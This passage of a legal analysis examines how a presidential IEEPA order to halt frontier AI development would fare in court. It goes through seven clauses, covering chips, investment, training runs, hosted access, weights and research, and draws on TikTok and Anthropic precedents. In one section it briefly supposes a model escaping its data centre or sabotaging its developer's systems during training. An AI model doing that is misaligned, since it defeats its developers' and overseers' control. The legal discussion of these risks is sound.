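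The two courts disagreed mainly about why the government had acted. The D.C. Circuit's decision has more authority, but it concerned what the military and its contractors may use, and a customer normally has wide freedom to choose its suppliers. A president who halted a developer's work for everyone would be acting as a regulator rather than a customer. Lin relied on that distinction when she refused to apply the more lenient test for disputes with government contractors, because the measures against Anthropic went far beyond ending a contract.

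Commerce's June 2026 export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also named only Anthropic, and it came while the lawsuit over the Pentagon's measures was still under way. The timing alone would not prove retaliation, because officials had pointed to a specific security problem with Fable. Anthropic would have needed evidence that officials treated a comparable model more leniently when its developer was less critical of the government.

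## Which parts of AI development could a halt order reach?

Suppose the president declares a national emergency over foreign misuse of advanced AI and issues an IEEPA order to halt frontier development. The Commerce Department enforces the order against every large American developer. It forbids:

1. buying, selling or renting AI chips and data-centre capacity in any deal in which a foreigner has an interest;
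2. foreign investment in frontier developers;
3. training runs that use more than 10^26 computing operations;
4. giving foreign nationals hosted access to frontier models;
5. sending model weights privately to anyone abroad;
6. publishing model weights openly;
7. publishing research on how to build such models.

A judge would not have to uphold or reject the whole order, and the clauses would probably fare very differently.

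| Clause | Foreign interest that IEEPA needs | Exposure to the informational materials exception | Exposure to the First Amendment | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chips and data centres | Clear while a foreign supplier, lender or customer is involved | Low | Low | Mostly survives |
| 2. Foreign investment | Clear | Very low | Low | Survives |
| 3. Training above 10^26 operations | Missing from most domestic runs | Low, unless officials say they want to stop information leaving | Low if the threshold covers every type of model | Probably fails against purely domestic runs |
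| 4. Hosted access for foreign nationals | Clear | High for replies sent abroad, none for replies inside the United States | Moderate | Uncertain |
| 5. Private transfer of weights abroad | Usually clear | High if weights are information | Low to moderate | Uncertain |
| 6. Open publication of weights | Doubtful before anyone abroad has a copy | Very high if weights are information | Moderate to high | More likely to fail than survive |
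| 7. Publication of research | Usually missing | Very high | Very high | Fails |

### Chips and foreign money

A Canadian company that rents chips in Texas has a contract for their use. A Taiwanese manufacturer has an interest in the chips it is selling, at least until the buyer has paid. Either would satisfy IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest.

The chip clause would work slowly against an American developer. Once the developer has paid for its chips and runs them in its own building, it can argue that no foreigner still has an interest in them. But Taiwanese factories make most of the fastest AI chips, so an import ban would limit how quickly the developer could expand or replace its equipment. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling wouldn't help the developer, because the majority named blocking imports as something IEEPA allows.

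Chips and electricity are not informational materials. The developer could cite Judge Nichols's newspaper example, in which a ban on selling ink to the *New York Times* counts as regulating the news, but it would need evidence that officials were trying to control information. The First Amendment probably wouldn't help either if the order's limits on chips applied equally to those used for language models and those used for weather forecasting.

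The developer's best remaining argument would be that officials applied the clause unevenly. WilmerHale notes that courts can set aside a sanctions decision if the agency treats similar companies differently without an adequate explanation. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans in June 2026 to extend its controls on Anthropic to other models with comparable hacking abilities. A chip ban that exempted one favoured laboratory would raise the same problem.

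The investment clause is the safest of the seven. A foreign fund that buys shares in a developer plainly acquires an interest in property, and shares are not information. The president can also block such deals through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions. President Trump used that process in August 2020 to order ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations. But a ban on foreign investment would not halt much by itself, because a developer with enough American money could keep training.

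### The November 2026 chip rule

BIS recently used restrictions on chips to control what foreign companies do with remote computers, although it acted under export law. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026).

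The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting chips abroad. Without the rule, a Chinese company could rent chips in a third country and train a model on them without importing any.

The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would need about ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers a good deal of computing that the hypothetical training clause would not.

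BIS made the supply of chips depend on who would use them, but did not ban prompts, outputs or weights. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS may have used chip supply as leverage because its power over remote access itself is doubtful. The pending Remote Access Security Act would fill that gap.

The informational materials exception doesn't apply to the rule, which is part of the Export Administration Regulations and rests mainly on ECRA. But the president could probably impose the same restriction under IEEPA, because its stated aim concerns chips. The exception also presumably protects only information entering or leaving the United States, and when a company in Beijing uses a data centre in Malaysia, the files travel between China and Malaysia.

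The rule would be much less useful for stopping an American training run, because a developer that buys and uses its chips in the United States exports nothing.

### Training inside the United States

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per word fragment in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion fragments, would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations and would fall under the ban. If an American company trains it in Texas on chips it owns, the government has to find a foreigner with an interest in the property.

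Officials could base an order on a foreign lender or shareholder, since IEEPA refers to "any interest". But freezing a whole data centre on that basis would invite another constitutional claim. WilmerHale describes a case in which a court held that OFAC's blocking of the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment. Courts disagree about whether the amendment applies to such orders, and at least one found a violation harmless. Still, the Ninth Circuit has observed that a blocking order "effectively shuts down the private entity", and judges may want a stronger foreign connection than a few shares before they allow a shutdown.

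Mark and Scher think the major questions doctrine would require Congress to pass a new law before an agency could demand approval for AI development. They accept that emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency. Their view fits the tariff ruling reasonably well, although only three justices in that majority relied on the doctrine.

The training clause could still stop a training run by a foreign-owned laboratory or for a foreign customer, but the chip clause already covers most of those runs. The training clause would mainly add domestic runs, which IEEPA is least likely to reach.

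### Answers, weights and research papers

The hosted access clause, like Commerce's June 2026 order against Fable 5, applies to foreign nationals wherever they live. If a Brazilian engineer in São Paulo uses an American model hosted in Virginia, the replies leave the country and the developer can invoke the informational materials exception. The engineer has no First Amendment rights in Brazil, so a constitutional claim would depend on the developer's own right to speak to her.

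If she moves to San Francisco, she loses the protection of the informational materials exception but gains First Amendment rights. The exception no longer helps because the replies now travel from Virginia to California, so nobody exports anything. She has freedom of speech because the Supreme Court recognised in 1945 that foreigners living in the United States have it. She is still a foreign national, so the foreign interest that IEEPA requires is still present.

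For replies sent abroad, the government would rely on OFAC's fully-created rule, because the model writes them after the customer pays. The developer could point out that government lawyers have used the exception to narrow a ban on services. In the case about sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court, they argued in *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that two human rights advocates had not shown that the sanctions restricted their work at all, partly because the exception limits which services are forbidden. That argument makes a very narrow reading of the exception somewhat harder to defend, though it doesn't establish that a chatbot's answers are exempt.

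The private transfer clause usually has a clear foreign link, because the recipient abroad acquires an interest in the weights. Until recently, the government could also argue that the weights fell under the exception's closing sentence, which excludes some items "otherwise controlled for export". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created a controlled classification for the weights of certain advanced closed models. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS formally removed that classification in the November 2026 rule.

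The government would now need a new export control before it could use that argument. If it wrote one under ECRA, it could stop the transfer without IEEPA.

Open publication is harder for the government to halt. A ban on all publication has a weak foreign link, because no foreigner has an interest in unreleased weights. Rewriting the clause to forbid only foreign downloads would make the foreign link clearer, but the clause would then explicitly ban an export. It would survive under IEEPA only if the judge decided that weights are not information or read the exception more narrowly.

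The research clause would almost certainly fail. Congress named publications in the exception, and a finished paper satisfies even OFAC's rule. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noted in *Marland* that the members of Congress who negotiated the 1994 amendment also wrote that embargoes must not limit cross-border trade in material protected by the First Amendment, even indirectly. An American scientist who submits a paper to an American journal might not be dealing in foreign property.

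A secrecy order would also be a prior restraint. Mark and Scher say commercial research may receive somewhat less First Amendment protection than academic research, but they still expect courts to presume such an order unconstitutional. They also describe a voluntary alternative from 1940, when physicists including Leo Szilard began withholding papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper contained measurements showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists, whose own measurements were wrong, turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it. A president could ask AI laboratories to withhold research in a similar way without invoking IEEPA.

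### Why the foreign link and the exception conflict

IEEPA's main power depends on a foreign interest in property, while its informational materials exception protects information that crosses a border. A sale to a foreign customer often involves both. When someone in Toronto buys a model's reply or a copy of its weights, her contract creates a foreign interest, and delivery to her is an export. If the customer is an American in Ohio, the developer can't use the exception, but the president also loses the clearest basis for his power.

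Chips and investment are different because the foreigner is trading hardware or money. The president's legal authority is therefore strongest when a deal involves a foreigner and transfers something other than information.

This is a problem for officials whichever of the two main reasons they might have for wanting a halt. Officials who fear foreign misuse will want to stop weights and answers from leaving the country, but the exception is strongest for those exports. Officials who fear that people will lose control of a very capable model will want to stop the largest training runs, whoever owns the chips, and most of those runs may have no adequate foreign link.

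Officials could try to avoid the problem by banning chip imports to stop domestic training. That would be easier to defend than a direct ban on training, but it would leave existing data centres running. They would also need to be careful about the reasons they gave.

### Two reasons for the same training ban

Suppose officials consider two explanations for the same clause on training runs. In one memorandum, they write that very large runs are dangerous in themselves, because a model might escape the data centre or sabotage its developer's systems before its release. In the other, they write that the finished models would give foreigners dangerous outputs, such as instructions for cyberattacks.

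Judge Beetlestone's effect test depends on how much the order disrupts the exchange of information. The choice of memorandum should make little difference under this test, because the same training runs stop either way. In *Marland*, more than 100 million people were about to lose an app they already used. A training ban would leave existing models available, so a judge would probably call its effect on answers from future models tangential. The developer would have a better case if it had already announced a date for publishing the new weights, because foreign users could then identify a particular file that the ban would keep from them.

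Judge Nichols's test depends on what officials said they wanted to control, so the reason they give in their memorandum could decide the case. If the reason is that a model might escape during training, the order should pass, because that risk is unrelated to what people abroad read. If the reason is that foreigners might get the model's outputs, the order would probably fail if those outputs count as information, because officials would have written that they wanted to keep information from leaving the country, and stopping the training would be an indirect way to do that. The government could reply that the outputs don't exist yet. Judge Nichols rejected OFAC's rule on unfinished material, but another judge might accept it.

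The risk that a model might escape is a better argument against applying the informational materials exception than the threat of foreign hackers, but it is a weaker basis for using IEEPA at all. The Act requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Foreign hackers easily meet that requirement, while a model that might escape from a building in Texas does not clearly do so. Although judges rarely second-guess a declared emergency, WilmerHale advises companies to consider whether the activity really arises abroad, and thinks courts may reject a measure that has no rational link to the emergency.

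Giving both explanations would be risky, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered every goal that officials had stated for the TikTok ban. A safer explanation would describe a foreign threat that doesn't involve information leaving the country, such as foreign agents taking control of a model during training and using it to damage American power stations. Officials would need evidence of this threat and would still have to find a foreign interest in the chips or the data centre.

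Government lawyers can't easily improve the explanation for an order later. Judge Nichols followed the usual rule for reviewing agency action and relied on the documents that officials had when they made the decision. That rule could be awkward for the government if the order was secret. Just Security pointed out in June 2026 that the government had published neither its order to Anthropic nor its reasons. In a lawsuit, the government would normally have to give the judge some record of why it acted, and that record might include an embarrassing memorandum.

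### How quickly could a court block the order?

TikTok obtained its first injunction nine days after it sued. Commerce published its list of prohibitions on 18 September 2020, and TikTok and the three video creators filed separate lawsuits the same day. TikTok asked for a preliminary injunction on 23 September. Judge Nichols heard argument on 27 September and blocked the app-store ban that evening, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

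The creators waited longer. On 26 September Judge Beetlestone refused them a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that a court can issue before it considers an injunction. They had not shown that the app-store ban would cause them irreparable harm, since it stopped new downloads and updates and they already had the app. On 13 October they asked for an injunction against the November prohibitions. They won it on 30 October, 13 days before the prohibitions were due to start.

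Both judges had a date to work towards, and TikTok had known since early August that restrictions were coming. A halt order might give developers far less warning. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the Fable order. Its customer Legion LegalTech sued 11 days later and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit, before any judge had ruled. A developer with its court papers ready might obtain a restraining order within a day or two, but without such an order, a sudden halt could easily last several weeks.

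To win an injunction, the developer would have to show that it was likely to win the case, that it would suffer harm a later ruling could not repair, and that the public interest favoured blocking the order. TikTok had been gaining 424,000 American users a day, and Judge Nichols accepted that people who left for other apps would probably not return. A developer could make the same argument if the order named only its models. The argument would be weaker if the order stopped every American developer, because only foreign rivals could then take its customers. A developer with a convincing First Amendment claim could show irreparable harm more easily, because the Supreme Court has treated even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable.

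The government would have a better chance on the public interest. In *Winter v. NRDC*, the 2008 case that sets the standard for injunctions, the Supreme Court removed limits on naval sonar exercises because the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to marine mammals. The Court did not have to decide whether the Navy had broken the law. In TikTok's case, Judge Nichols thought the government had ample evidence about China in general but less about TikTok itself. He also wrote that the public gains nothing from an unlawful measure. The government would be in a stronger position than in 2020 if it had detailed test results showing that a particular model was dangerous.

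A judge's mistake is most dangerous when it allows open publication. If a judge lets a developer publish its weights and a higher court reverses the ruling a month later, nobody can recall the copies. A judge might therefore leave the ban on publication in force while deciding the case, even with serious doubts about whether it is lawful. Letting a developer resume hosted access carries less risk, because the developer can switch the service off again.

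### Could part of the order survive?

A court could block some clauses of a halt order and leave the others in force. In September 2020, Judge Nichols blocked only the app-store ban on TikTok because the other measures would not cause immediate harm, and he wanted more time and a fuller record before deciding on them. If a halt order stopped hosted access at once but delayed the limit on training for three months, a judge could likewise block the access clause first and rule on the training limit later.

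In December, he blocked all the remaining TikTok measures because they had the same two goals. The seven clauses have less in common, so a defect in the ban on research papers wouldn't make it unlawful to stop a foreign fund from buying shares.

When part of a regulation is unlawful, courts usually ask whether the rest can work without it and whether the agency would have adopted the rest anyway. In *K Mart v. Cartier* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down one part of a customs regulation and kept the others on that basis. Officials could improve the order's chances in court by explaining each clause separately and stating that they would have issued each one alone. Writing that all seven clauses were meant to keep information about AI from foreigners might endanger even the chip clause.

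Some clauses would be hard to split into protected and unprotected parts. A judge might want to protect replies to users abroad but let the government block services such as repairing a foreign company's servers. But Judge Nichols declined to sort TikTok's traffic at the preliminary stage, and another judge might likewise block enforcement of the whole hosted access clause until a final ruling.

Partial relief could also have strange results. If the court blocked the clause on open publication but upheld the one on hosted access, a developer could publish its weights worldwide but could not answer a question from a customer in Toronto. The government might then argue that the two clauses only make sense together, but the judge might respond by blocking both.

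One developer's victory would not necessarily protect other companies. Judge Beetlestone's injunction applied nationwide, but in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect people who have not sued. The justices left open whether judges can set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. That Act covers a Commerce Department rule issued under IEEPA but not an order by the president, so a developer would have more possible remedies if Commerce wrote the detailed prohibitions. It might make sense for several developers to sue at once. Judge Nichols granted TikTok its second injunction even though the creators already had one, because an appeals court could have lifted theirs at any time.

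The government could also try again after losing. Judge Beetlestone refused to block measures that Commerce might adopt later, and Judge Nichols suggested that officials might have lawful options if they pursued different goals. President Trump's tariffs are an example of repeated attempts. According to a *Complaint* (2026) filed in August, the trade court rejected IEEPA as a basis for them and later rejected section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. A developer that defeated the limit on training could face the same limit a few weeks later, with a new explanation or under a different statute.
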